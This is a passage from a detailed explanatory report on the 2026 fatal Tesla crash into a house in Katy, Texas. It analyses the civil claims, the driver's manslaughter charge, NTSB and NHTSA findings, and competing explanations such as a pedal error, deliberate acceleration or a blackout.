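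Tesla may have a further defence against punitive damages because Texas, with a few exceptions, does not allow them against one defendant for another person's criminal act. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter in July, and Tesla could invoke this rule if a jury convicts him. The family would reply that they want to punish Tesla for its own design decisions.

### Whether *Benavides* carries over to Katy

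The Florida verdict does not bind a Texas court. It came from a federal jury that applied another state's law to an older system. It could influence the Barbours' case through the evidence that emerged in the Florida case and as an example of how jurors may think.

The argument for applying the Florida verdict starts with the similarities between the two crashes. In both, the driver pressed the accelerator, drove far above the speed limit and continued straight where the road did not, and the person who died had never agreed to Tesla's terms. Tesla blamed the driver in Florida as well. According to Marquette University Law School, the judge there largely rejected that as a reason to end the case before trial. The jury then found both the driver and the car's design responsible. Electrek argues that jurors will therefore also consider what led the driver to press the accelerator. It attributes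 the Florida verdict to Tesla's marketing and weak driver monitoring, though the verdict did not show that these were the jury's reasons.

The other side argues that a fully pressed accelerator breaks the causal link between the software and the crash. Nkozi Knight, commenting on Marquette Law School's post, wrote that full accelerator input "is not passive supervision. It is active human control." The Key Largo driver pressed the pedal only lightly, and his decisive mistake was to stop looking at the road, which a louder alert or stricter monitoring might have corrected. In Katy, the driver's own input produced the speed that made the crash unavoidable. Knight would still ask why the car did not cut power after leaving the road, but treats this as secondary. Tesla argued more generally in its motion after the Florida trial that auto manufacturers "do not insure the world against harms caused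 by reckless drivers," as quoted in Techyes' *Tesla wrongful death verdict court toss*.

Under Texas law, a later act breaks the chain of causation only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, which gives the family a good answer to part of Tesla's argument. Tesla's manual suggests pressing the accelerator lightly in some situations while the software is driving, so the company foresaw that drivers would use the pedal then. Tesla also sells a feature to limit the damage when drivers floor the wrong pedal, so it foresaw that they would sometimes make that mistake. A driver who deliberately accelerated to 73 mph toward a dead end would be harder for Tesla to foresee, or at least Tesla would have more reason to disclaim responsibility.

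Besides foreseeability, the family must show that the crash would not have happened without the defect. If the software startled the driver, its behaviour helped cause him to press the pedal. If he was impatient with it, the link is weaker, since people also speed in cars without such software. If he would have pressed the pedal anyway, the family can argue only that the car should have limited what the pedal could do.

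*Benavides* therefore helps the family mainly by countering the claim that a driver's fault clears Tesla of liability. It is a poor guide to how a jury would divide fault here. If the pedal data hold up and nothing in the logs implicates the software, a jury that blamed Tesla at all would probably assign it less than the 33% in *Benavides*. In another Florida case, in which an 18-year-old drove a Tesla at 116 mph before a fatal crash, the company's share was 1%, according to WLRN's *Appeals court says Tesla only 1% responsible in lawsuit* (2025).

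Much depends on why the driver pressed the accelerator, and he is best placed to explain it. The family's lawyers can question him under oath in the civil case. But he has faced a criminal charge over the crash since July, so he can refuse to answer, and his lawyers will almost certainly advise him to.

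## The manslaughter charge against the driver, from 1 July

Harris County prosecutors charged the driver with one count of manslaughter on Wednesday 1 July, twelve days after the crash. Deputies arrested him the same day, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from an affidavit, the sworn statement that investigators file to justify an arrest. It presents only the investigators' side and has to show just probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the driver committed the crime. At a trial, prosecutors would have to prove the charge beyond a reasonable doubt.

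### From the last delivery to the house

The driver was delivering food for DoorDash that evening. He had used FSD (Supervised) for several deliveries without problems, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). Video shows him completing a delivery, apparently his last, at about 8:02 p.m., according to KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy-area home* (2026). The NTSB put the crash at about 8:03, so the events described in the affidavit probably took little more than a minute.

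KPRC, ABC7 Chicago, Fox 26 Houston and Electrek each describe parts of the affidavit and related court papers. Together they give this sequence:

1. The driver gets back into the car, and the software drives it through the neighbourhood.
2. The car slows almost to a stop at a stop sign. The driver presses the accelerator, and the car rolls through the intersection.
3. On Rose Hollow Lane, the software signals left and starts steering left, toward Park Brush Lane.
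4. The driver presses the accelerator again. The steering wheel turns to the right, and the car continues along Rose Hollow Lane.
5. He presses steadily harder until the pedal reaches 100%.
6. After about six seconds, the car reaches 73 mph. It hits a curb, leaves the ground and goes through the front of the house.

There may have been more than two presses, because the affidavit has him pressing the pedal "several times" in the neighbourhood, according to TechSpot.

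Traffic must turn right at the end of Rose Hollow Lane, but the car reached Park Brush Lane before that point. If Fox 26 Houston identified the street correctly, the software was not trying to turn left where there was no road.

The accounts that the wheel turned right and that the car continued straight can both be true, because a wheel that has started turning left has to come back to the right before the car can go straight.

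It is still unclear whether the driver or the software turned the wheel. ABC7 Chicago reports only that the driver did not try to steer away from the house. If he pulled the wheel back, he was awake and chose not to take the turn, which would greatly help the prosecution. If the software straightened it, nothing about him can be inferred from the movement.

Investigators also emphasised that the driver never touched the brake pedal in the final minute. That minute covers nearly the whole drive since his last delivery, and the software handled the braking for most of it, so only the last six seconds or so count against him.

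### Six seconds to 73 mph

A speed of 73 mph is 32.6 metres per second. None of the accounts gives the car's speed when the driver pressed the pedal for the second time, so any calculation has to assume one. A car starting a turn at a residential junction might be going 10 mph, or 4.5 m/s. Its average acceleration over six seconds would then be

(32.6 − 4.5) ÷ 6 ≈ 4.7 m/s²

and, if it gained speed evenly, it would cover

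½ × (4.5 + 32.6) × 6 ≈ 110 metres.

Other starting speeds change the result only moderately.

| Assumed starting speed | Average acceleration | Distance in six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mph | 5.4 m/s² | 98 m (320 ft) |
| 10 mph | 4.7 m/s² | 111 m (365 ft) |
| 25 mph | 3.6 m/s² | 131 m (430 ft) |

Anyone can check the six-second figure by measuring the distance from Park Brush Lane to the house. If the distance is far outside the range the car could have covered in six seconds, either the timing or the reported position of the second press is wrong.

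The car could accelerate this quickly. Tesla rated that year's long-range, rear-wheel-drive Model 3 at about 4.9 seconds from 0 to 60 mph, an average of 5.5 m/s², and the Performance version at about 2.9 seconds. Acceleration falls off at higher speeds, so the rear-wheel-drive car would have needed close to full power for nearly all of the six seconds. At full power, the Performance version would have passed 73 mph well before then, so if the car was that version, the driver must have pressed the pedal only part of the way for some of the time.

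It is unclear whether the driver held the pedal to the floor for the whole six seconds or only reached 100% during that time. The calculation can't determine this because it depends on the version of the car, and the NTSB identifies the car only as a 2025 Model 3. The recorded pedal positions would show how long the pedal was at 100%.

Assuming the car was travelling at 10 mph when the driver pressed the accelerator, it passed the 30 mph limit about two seconds later. He then had roughly four seconds to lift his foot before impact, while the car pushed him into his seat with nearly half the force of gravity. On a dry road, he could still have stopped short of the house by braking fully as late as about a second and a half before impact. A conscious driver who knew which pedal he was pressing therefore had time to change his mind, but one who thought he was already braking had no reason to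 move his foot.

At 73 mph, the Tesla hit with about six times the energy it would have had at the speed limit.

### What the driver said he remembered

The driver told first responders that he had been making deliveries in Full Self-Driving mode and had "passed out" before the crash. He told investigators that the last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6 with the software on. He also remembered changing the music, looking at the navigation screen and then the crash, according to KPRC. He denied any dizziness, blurred vision or headache beforehand.

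These statements don't fit together well. The crash came about a minute after he left his last delivery, so he had almost certainly been on Highway 6 before that delivery. In the video of the delivery, he appeared alert and walked normally. If Highway 6 was his last memory, he has forgotten a period when he was awake and walking, so his failure to remember the final six seconds is poor evidence that he was unconscious during them.

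A gap like this can be innocent, since a blow to the head can erase the memory of the minutes before it, and the driver had just hit a house at 73 mph. But deputies who spoke to him in hospital found him "awake, alert, coherent", and the NTSB described his injuries as minor. He also had an obvious reason to say he had passed out. The conflicting versions will probably hurt him if he testifies, though statements made in an ambulance after a violent crash shouldn't carry much weight either way.

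### What the tests and the phone searches can prove

Hospital tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. This makes a stroke or heart attack unlikely, because both usually leave damage that doctors can find. The tests are weaker evidence against a seizure, since brain activity can look normal soon afterwards. They are weaker still against a simple faint, which may leave no trace, and no test can show afterwards that a driver fell asleep.

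He also tested negative for alcohol and common street drugs, which rules out the most common causes of a crash like this and supports early reports that he seemed sober. But those results don't cover every medicine that causes drowsiness. Two sedating antihistamines, along with alcohol, contributed to the Spring crash, and none of the news accounts mentions whether the laboratory tested for such drugs here.

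In a one-page bail motion, prosecutors claimed more than the tests support. They wrote that the driver drove past a group of young children and through the house while "completely sober, awake, and alert", according to Covering Katy News. The evidence that he was awake comes from the video of the delivery, about a minute before the crash, and from the deputies who met him afterward. Footage from the cabin camera would be the most direct evidence for the seconds in between. The news accounts list dash-camera and exterior video among the evidence, but no cabin video.

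The sheriff's first statement, in June, had ruled out a malfunction only in general terms. The mechanical checks were more specific. Investigators found no stuck accelerator and no floor mat caught on the pedal, either of which could have kept the pedal down without a foot on it. Together with the data, this is good evidence that the driver's foot was pressing the pedal, but it does not show why. Investigators also consulted a specialist in reconstructing Tesla crashes. The news accounts do not indicate that anyone tested how the software had handled the turn.

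The driver's phone searches are the only published evidence of what he thought about the software before the crash. In May he searched Google for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid" and "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough 2026". Electrek reports that prosecutors are using the searches as evidence that he overrode the speed on purpose.

The searches support that reading of the press at the stop sign, because a man who finds the software slow has a reason to hurry it along. They are much weaker evidence that he meant to reach 73 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Someone who wants a car to drive less timidly in the city doesn't usually want it to go through a neighbourhood at highway speed. The searches could also help the defence, because a driver who often hurries the car along will tend to keep his foot near the accelerator and is more likely to press it by mistake.

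### Manslaughter in Texas

A person commits manslaughter in Texas by recklessly causing someone's death. Under the state's penal code, a defendant acted recklessly if he was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregarded it, and if doing so was a gross deviation from the care an ordinary person would take in his position. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he meant to hurt anyone.

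Manslaughter is a second-degree felony (Travis County District Attorney's Office, 2025) and carries 2 to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. A jury can recommend probation if it sets a sentence of ten years or less and the defendant has no earlier felony conviction. If the driver was unaware of the risk but should have been aware of it, the crime is criminally negligent homicide, which carries 180 days to two years in a state jail.

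Texas also punishes only voluntary conduct. Its courts interpret this narrowly, asking whether the defendant moved his own body, not whether he wanted the result.

Texas prosecutors who charge recklessness must specify the acts they consider reckless. According to KPRC, investigators alleged that the driver accelerated to an excessive speed, failed to brake, left the roadway and crashed into the house. They did not list looking at the screen or trusting the software. The current charge therefore depends on the driver's actions in the last few seconds before the crash, although an indictment could word it differently.

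### A deliberate press, a mistake or a loss of consciousness

If the driver floored the accelerator on purpose, the prosecution has a strong case. He would have acted voluntarily, and almost anyone would know that driving 73 mph on a residential street is dangerous, particularly with children nearby. His best defense would be that he did not appreciate the risk because he expected the software to keep steering and to brake if necessary. Some drivers do believe such things, as the Key Largo driver did about parked vehicles. But Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible for the speed at all times, and jurors may decide that no belief about the software justifies going that fast.

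If the driver pressed the wrong pedal by mistake, the act would still count as voluntary, since he moved his own foot. He should still be acquitted of manslaughter, because a man who thinks he is braking is not consciously disregarding the risk of speeding. Prosecutors would probably reply that nobody makes this mistake for six seconds while the car surges forward. But drivers who confuse the pedals often press harder when the car fails to slow, and the steadily rising pressure in the affidavit fits this about as well as it fits a deliberate press.

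Pressing the accelerator by mistake might still amount to criminally negligent homicide, but even that isn't certain. In *Queeman v. State* (2017), Texas's highest criminal court found insufficient evidence of that crime against a driver who failed to control his speed and keep a safe distance before a fatal collision. The court required more than ordinary carelessness. The Katy driver's speed was far more extreme, but if he never meant to accelerate, it doesn't show how careless he was.

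If the driver was unconscious, he did not press the pedal voluntarily and is not guilty based on the acts investigators listed. Prosecutors could then convict him only for something he did earlier, such as driving when he knew he might black out. New York's highest court allowed a prosecution on that basis in *People v. Decina* (1956), where the driver knew he was prone to seizures. The Katy driver said he has no history of seizures and denied feeling ill. His statements suggest he had no warning to ignore, but they also make a sudden blackout less believable.

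The driver needs only to leave the jury with a reasonable doubt about whether he acted voluntarily and knew the risk. He does not have to prove a mistake or a blackout. The data are good evidence of what his foot did, but using them to prove what he knew is much harder.

### The earlier prosecution of an Autopilot driver

A law professor wrote in Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* that, to his knowledge, this is only the second criminal prosecution over a crash caused by misuse of a driver-assistance system. That count is probably a little low. For example, Pennsylvania authorities charged a Ford driver in 2024 over a crash that killed two men while the car's driver assistance was on, though they also accused her of driving drunk.

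He had in mind the earlier case of Kevin Aziz Riad, whose Tesla Model S ran a red light in the Los Angeles area in 2019 with Autopilot on and killed two people. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and he pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2022). Claims Journal (2022) described it as the first criminal case against a driver who was using partly automated driving technology, and reported that prosecutors had asked to postpone the trial that November. Riad pleaded no contest in 2023 without going to trial and received probation.

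That outcome is weak evidence of how the Katy case will end. Riad failed to act when the car ran the light, whereas the Katy driver allegedly caused the speed himself, which most people would consider worse. But California charged Riad with gross negligence, which a jury can find if a reasonable person would have recognised the danger. Texas prosecutors have to prove that this driver recognised it himself.

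The professor welcomes the use of criminal law in such cases, noting that the Key Largo driver was fined only $1,000 and settled the claims against him. The threat of prison may well make some drivers more careful about speeding or using their phones. It can do little to prevent wrong-pedal errors or blackouts, because drivers don't choose them.

### The case since July

Prosecutors asked for bail of $200,000. On 2 July a judge set it at $150,000 and ordered the driver to wear an ankle monitor and not to drive, according to Reuters. Other conditions include supervision, no alcohol and no travel beyond Harris County and neighbouring counties without permission, Covering Katy News reported. The driver's lawyer, Andrew Herreth, declined to comment to the outlet on the bail motion.

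The court scheduled an arraignment for 6 July. Covering Katy News published the last report on the criminal case in mid-July. The driver was then still in the Harris County Jail, and his next appearance in the 208th District Court was set for 10 August. By early December, no news report had mentioned an indictment, a plea or a trial date.

The case may still be moving forward, since a Texas felony normally needs a grand jury indictment before trial and local reporters often miss routine hearings. If prosecutors are not ready for trial within 90 days of a felony defendant's detention, which here would have been late September, the court must release him on bail he can afford or on his own promise to appear. A court can also dismiss a charge if no indictment follows within 180 days or by the end of its next term, whichever is later, unless prosecutors show good cause. Counting from the arrest,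 the 180 days end on 28 December 2026.

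## The NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July and the explanations it leaves

Two weeks after prosecutors charged the driver, the NTSB published its preliminary report on the crash, which is about a page long.

### What the NTSB found

The NTSB wrote that the driver "had engaged" FSD (Supervised) at the time of the crash, and that before the crash he "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed. The agency based its findings about the override and the speed on electronic data recovered from the car, and its account of the car's path on security camera footage.

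The system could have been on while the driver pressed the accelerator, because pressing it overrides the software's speed without switching the system off. Pearl (2026), in *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash*, compares this to old-fashioned cruise control. The NTSB was describing the time of the crash, so "had engaged" most naturally means that the system was still on, though it could mean only that the driver had switched it on earlier in the drive.

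The report gives no timings and doesn't cover how long the driver held the pedal, who was steering, whether he braked, whether the car warned him or whether he was conscious. Most of what the public knows about those points comes from the affidavit and so depends on the sheriff's investigators.

The NTSB does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal, and it names no probable cause. All aspects of the crash remain under investigation. The agency says it intends to issue safety recommendations, but it says this routinely, so the statement does not mean that investigators have found something to fix.

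When the NTSB released its preliminary report on the Spring crash in 2021, it warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause, and its later findings show why. In October 2021 the agency reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8%. Sixteen months later, it attributed this to alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

### How news reports read the findings

Most outlets reported the accelerator position and speed correctly but differed over what they meant. In *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, Shepardson (2026) reported both and wrote that the findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. That is fair, though the findings do not prove the argument. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) also quoted both, along with the NTSB's statement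 that it had not yet determined the cause.

The NTSB did not find that the driver, rather than the software, caused the crash, and it did not clear the software. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* attributes the first finding to the NTSB in its summary, then says that this finding clears the software.

Other reports treated the override as if it contradicted the driver's claim that the software was on. The NTSB had confirmed that the system was engaged, but Engadget wrote that the investigation had contradicted local authorities' initial reports that it was. Condon also contrasted the override with the driver's claim, but he was more careful about blame and wrote only that the data suggested the software was not at fault. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* still used the old product name.

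The subheading of Pearl's article, that the finding exonerates the software "in a way", is more accurate. If the data are right, the software did not make the car drive through a neighbourhood at 70 mph, but it may still have done something that led the driver to press the pedal.

### Tesla and the sheriff's office as parties

The NTSB has a small staff and borrows technical specialists from "parties", organisations whose people, work or products were involved in an accident. The specialists work under an NTSB investigator and help collect and check the facts. A party may also submit its own view of the cause, but the parties take no part when NTSB staff write the analysis or when the board's members vote on the cause. The rules keep out lawyers, insurers and anyone representing people with claims, so neither the Barbours' lawyers nor the driver's can take part.

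Tesla's participation in the investigation is useful because its engineers understand the car's logs best. The drawback is that the company helps interpret evidence about its own product.

The NTSB has previously completed an investigation of a Tesla crash without the company as a party. In April 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had published details of the crash and blamed the driver while the investigation was under way. Parties may not release such information without the agency's approval. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice. In 2020 the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car off its path because of the system's limitations, and that the driver had been distracted and had relied too much on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla's monitoring of the driver.

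The sheriff's office has a stake as well, since its investigators built the case against the driver in Katy.

Tesla, the sheriff's office and the NTSB all took their figures from the same car, and the NTSB may have worked from the data that the sheriff's investigators had already downloaded. Their agreement is therefore a weak check on the pedal sensors' accuracy. Two local reports made the evidence sound more independent than it is. Covering Katy News wrote that the NTSB's findings "independently corroborate" what Tesla had released, and *Preliminary NTSB findings* (McClenagan, 2026) reported that they corroborated the findings of local law enforcement.

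NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) describes problems the agency found with such data in an earlier review. The agency compared data from the event data recorder in a crashed 2018 Model 3 with Tesla's log of the same crash. The speed, pedal and steering readings matched closely, but the recorder had not captured a late press of the brake. Staff also noticed that recorder reports from several Model 3s had the sign of the acceleration reversed, so that a car gaining speed appeared to be slowing down. Tesla confirmed the error and said it had corrected the service that produced the reports. Decoded data can therefore contain mistakes, but investigators have a good chance of catching them by comparing two records.

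The same review found that the log stored the pedal position only once a second. If the Katy affidavit's figure of about six seconds comes from a similar log, it could be off by roughly a second.

### The wait for a final report

The NTSB usually takes one to two years to investigate a crash like this. It took 22 months for the Spring crash and 23 for the Mountain View crash, so a final report on Katy is likely between mid-2027 and mid-2028. By early December 2026, no news report had mentioned a public docket or any further NTSB findings, which is normal at this stage.

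The criminal case could reach trial first. Federal law bars the NTSB's reports, including its finding of the crash's probable cause, from evidence in suits for damages such as the Barbours', but courts may admit the investigators' factual reports. The facts in the docket could therefore matter more to the family's lawsuit than the board's conclusion.

### How drivers come to press the wrong pedal

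Pedal misapplication causes about 16,000 crashes a year in the United States, according to an estimate commonly attributed to NHTSA. That is well under 1% of police-reported crashes. Lococo and colleagues, who studied North Carolina police reports for the agency in 2012, found that women were driving in nearly two-thirds of the pedal-error crashes there, and that the youngest and oldest drivers were overrepresented. A 44-year-old man is therefore not the typical driver in such a crash, but this should lower the odds of a pedal error in Katy only a little, because middle-aged men make the mistake too.

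In an influential 1989 explanation of pedal errors, the psychologist Richard Schmidt proposed that the driver intends to press the brake, but his foot lands on the accelerator because leg movements vary slightly from one attempt to the next. The driver feels a pedal go down, so he believes he is braking. When the car surges, he pushes harder, and panic may stop him from checking his foot for several seconds.

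Pedal errors can last longer than the accelerator press in Katy. In 2003 an 86-year-old man drove through a farmers' market in Santa Monica, California, and killed ten people. The NTSB attributed the crash to unintended acceleration after he pressed the wrong pedal. His car went nearly 1,000 feet, which takes about 11 seconds even at 60 mph.

### NHTSA's reviews of sudden acceleration in Teslas

The closest comparison with the Katy crash is a review that NHTSA finished in January 2021. Brian Sparks, a well-known Tesla short-seller according to EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026), had asked the agency to order a recall over sudden unintended acceleration. The request covered 662,109 cars, according to NHTSA's *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2021).

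Staff looked at 217 crashes and set six aside as unrelated to the complaint. They had data from the recorder, Tesla's logs or video for 118 of the 217. From the data, NHTSA reported that among the sudden-acceleration crashes

- the driver pressed the accelerator to 85% or more in 97%,
- the hardest press began within two seconds of impact in 97%, and
- the driver never braked in 90%, and braked only in the last second in the rest.

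The agency concluded that the drivers had meant to brake. About half of the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car. Tesla's software for catching pedal errors acted in only about 13% of the crashes with logs, largely because Tesla designed it for cars moving straight toward an obstacle and most of these drivers were turning.

The Katy crash resembles these in how far the accelerator went down and in the lack of a brake press. It differs in its setting, because 86% of the sudden-acceleration crashes happened in parking lots, driveways and similar places. It also lasted longer, but a car that surges in a parking lot usually hits something within two or three seconds, so these crashes can't show how long the drivers would have kept pressing if the way ahead had been clear.

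The review also provides evidence against the theory of an electronic fault. The two sensors on each pedal have separate power supplies, and one sensor's voltage rises half as steeply as the other's, so a stray voltage that affected both equally would make their readings disagree. A separate processor also compares the power the driver requests with the power the motor delivers. NHTSA found relevant faults in the service records of only two of 204 cars. One had a motor fault and lost power. In the other, the driver's foot had apparently damaged the pedal during the crash, and the car cut the motor's power within 0.04 seconds of detecting the damage. The agency relied on Tesla for some of the circuit details, which is a weakness, though the service records and crash data also count against an electronic fault.

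Two later petitions raised different theories. In one, Costas Lakafossis, an accident investigator, blamed one-pedal driving, in which the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator. He argued that drivers lose the habit of braking and then press the wrong pedal under stress. NHTSA's *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) records that the agency rejected the petition in March 2026, after a review covering 2,259,157 Teslas. The agency found only a handful of collisions that might fit the theory, and in those the cars had responded properly to their drivers. The petition did not concern driving software, which leaves the driver far less braking to do than one-pedal driving does.

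The other petition, which NHTSA took up in June 2023, alleges an electrical defect. NHTSA's *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023) estimates that the petition covers 1.8 million cars. According to EVXL, it draws on a theory by Ronald Belt that voltage spikes in the inverter, which supplies power to the motor, can create false accelerator signals. In its 2021 review, NHTSA rejected two of Belt's earlier theories, one of which relied on the reversed acceleration figures. NHTSA had not resolved the petition by March 2026, when InsideEVs also listed a separate inquiry into unintended acceleration among the agency's open Tesla cases. Neither petition covers cars newer than 2023, so a ruling on either would not settle whether the Katy car had a fault.

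### Five explanations compared

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate acceleration | He had sped the car up at a stop sign moments earlier, and had searched online for complaints that the software was too timid | He did not brake or steer away from the house, and no motive for hitting it has emerged | Cabin video, the full pedal record and his own testimony |
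| Wrong pedal | A floored accelerator and no braking are typical of pedal errors | The press lasted longer than in most known Tesla cases, and he has not said that he tried to brake | Whether he lifted his foot just before the final press, and what he was reacting to |
| Loss of consciousness | He said he passed out, and he took no action to avoid the house | He had pressed the pedal at the stop sign moments earlier, and tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack | Cabin video, further medical tests and the force on the steering wheel |
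| Mechanical or electronic fault | Other owners report similar events, and one federal petition remained open in March 2026 | Investigators found no stuck pedal, the sensors check each other, and he never braked | Tests of the pedal, and a comparison of both sensor signals with the motor's output |
| A software action that startled him | The software was starting a left turn when he pressed the pedal | Nobody has shown that the turn was abrupt or wrong, and he has not described being startled | The planned route, the steering record and cabin video |

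The explanations overlap. A startled driver could press the wrong pedal, and so could a driver who was speeding on purpose and then tried to stop.

A fault in the car is the least likely of the five explanations, partly because it would not explain the missing brake press. A driver whose car accelerates by itself normally brakes. In the Teslas that NHTSA reviewed, the brakes worked independently of the motor, and pressing both pedals cut or limited the motor's power. A fault would therefore have had to coincide with something else, such as the driver being unconscious or pressing the wrong pedal, and pressing the wrong pedal could explain the crash without a fault.

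Physical defects can jam a pedal. Tesla recalled 3,878 Cybertrucks in April 2024 because a pedal pad could come loose and catch on the trim, according to EVXL. That kind of failure usually leaves physical evidence, and investigators in Katy found nothing holding the pedal down.

Loss of consciousness is possible but hard to fit into the time available. Electrek puts the software's left turn only seconds after the pedal press at the stop sign, which suggests that the driver was awake until almost the end. A limp foot can rest on a pedal but is unlikely to press it steadily harder all the way to the floor. A seizure that stiffened the leg could do that, and the hospital tests don't fully exclude one, but it would be an unusual event and would have had to happen at just that moment.

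The strongest remaining explanations are deliberate acceleration and a pedal error. Deliberate acceleration better explains the start of the crash, since an impatient driver could plausibly press the accelerator during a slow turn, as this one had just done at a stop sign. A pedal error better explains why he kept the accelerator fully pressed as the car approached the house, since even a reckless driver usually brakes before hitting something. If he accelerated deliberately, he might have expected the software to turn or stop the car, but there is no published evidence of what he expected.

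A pedal error explains the final moments well, because a driver who thinks he is braking will press hardest just before impact. It doesn't make clear why he would have tried to brake at all, since the software was already controlling the speed, unless something alarmed him. He may have pressed the accelerator lightly to speed up, been surprised by the surge, and then pushed down on the same pedal, thinking it was the brake.

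The pedal record could help distinguish between these explanations. In the driveway crash that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver had taken her foot off the accelerator, and the pedal then went from 0% to 88% in about a second, as expected if she was trying to brake hard. A similar jump in Katy would make a pedal error more likely. If the pressure rose slowly from a light press without a release, the Katy driver is less likely to have been trying to move his foot to the brake, though he could still have mistaken the accelerator for the brake.

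Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, is the main proponent of the startled-driver theory and calls the crash "a panicked wrong-pedal grab". His theory offers a reason for the driver's alarm, which a plain pedal error does not. But by Lambert's own account, the car was signalling and turning toward the next delivery, so an attentive driver had little reason to be startled. A driver who had been looking at the screen might have been startled, and the Katy driver did remember looking at it, but could not reliably recall when.

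Lambert also asks whether the crash would have happened if the driver had not been using the software. Quite possibly it would not have, at least in this form, but that would be equally true if the software had made an ordinary turn and the driver had misjudged his response. Investigators could help settle whether the turn was ordinary by testing how the same software version handles it with an attentive driver.

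## Federal defect investigations of Full Self-Driving, 2024 to 2026

NHTSA's special investigation covers only the Katy crash. When it happened, the agency was already running two defect investigations of FSD, which could lead to a recall of millions of cars, and auditing how promptly Tesla reports crashes. A death with the software engaged was therefore bound to attract attention, although none of those three inquiries concerns drivers who override the software with the accelerator.

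| Inquiry | Opened | Alleged problem | US cars covered | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor visibility | October 2024 | FSD does not notice that its cameras can't see properly, or does not warn the driver appropriately | 3,203,754 | Engineering analysis |
| Traffic violations | October 2025 | FSD runs red lights or enters the wrong lane, or gives inadequate warning of what it will do | 2,882,566 | Preliminary evaluation |
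| Late crash reports | August 2025 | Tesla reported crashes months after they happened | Not applicable | Audit |

As far as the public record shows, NHTSA had not closed any of these inquiries by then, and none had led to a recall.

### Crashes in poor visibility

FSD uses only cameras to monitor the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when conditions such as glare or dust impair the cameras, and to alert the driver. On 17 October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how well this software works.

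The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it ended that stage on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in the crashes it reviewed either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

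The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes there may have been more such crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data kept the company from identifying them consistently.

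NHTSA then opened an engineering analysis and raised the estimated number of cars under investigation from 2.4 million to 3.2 million (NHTSA, 2026). The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA aims to finish this stage within 18 months, by September 2027.

NHTSA's most recent published step is a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency demands everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

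Much of the letter is about what drivers believe FSD can do. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, Musk shared a video of a driver making espresso with his legs crossed away from the pedals. Tesla also had to list every form of misuse it considered when developing FSD and what it did about each. Its answers were due on 12 August.

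The Katy crash does not fit this alleged defect. The evening was clear and still light, and nobody has reported that the cameras failed to detect the road. The questions about misuse are more relevant, because Tesla's answers could show whether it had planned for a driver who floors the accelerator while FSD is steering.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened its second investigation on 7 October 2025, based on 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. Owners reported most of the incidents in complaints, which describe two main kinds of error.

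In the first, FSD drove into an intersection against a red light. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 18 complaints of problems at red lights and six crashes reported by Tesla, four of which involved injuries. In some incidents the car had apparently stopped for the light, then started moving while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

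In the second, FSD entered or tried to enter oncoming lanes, sometimes with little notice to the driver. NHTSA also had reports of cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from through lanes.

Complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The rise may partly reflect publicity, since owners who read about an investigation are more likely to complain. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA's eight-month target for a preliminary evaluation passed in June, but the missed target is weak evidence of the outcome, because the same stage took 17 months in the visibility investigation.

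The alleged defect in this inquiry covers how FSD itself responds to signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it warns the driver before acting. In Katy, the car rolled through a stop sign and then went more than 40 mph over the limit, but court papers indicate that the driver was pressing the accelerator both times. The left turn before the crash would fall within that scope only if it was unlawful or came without adequate warning, and the car had reportedly signalled first.

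### Why an override counts differently

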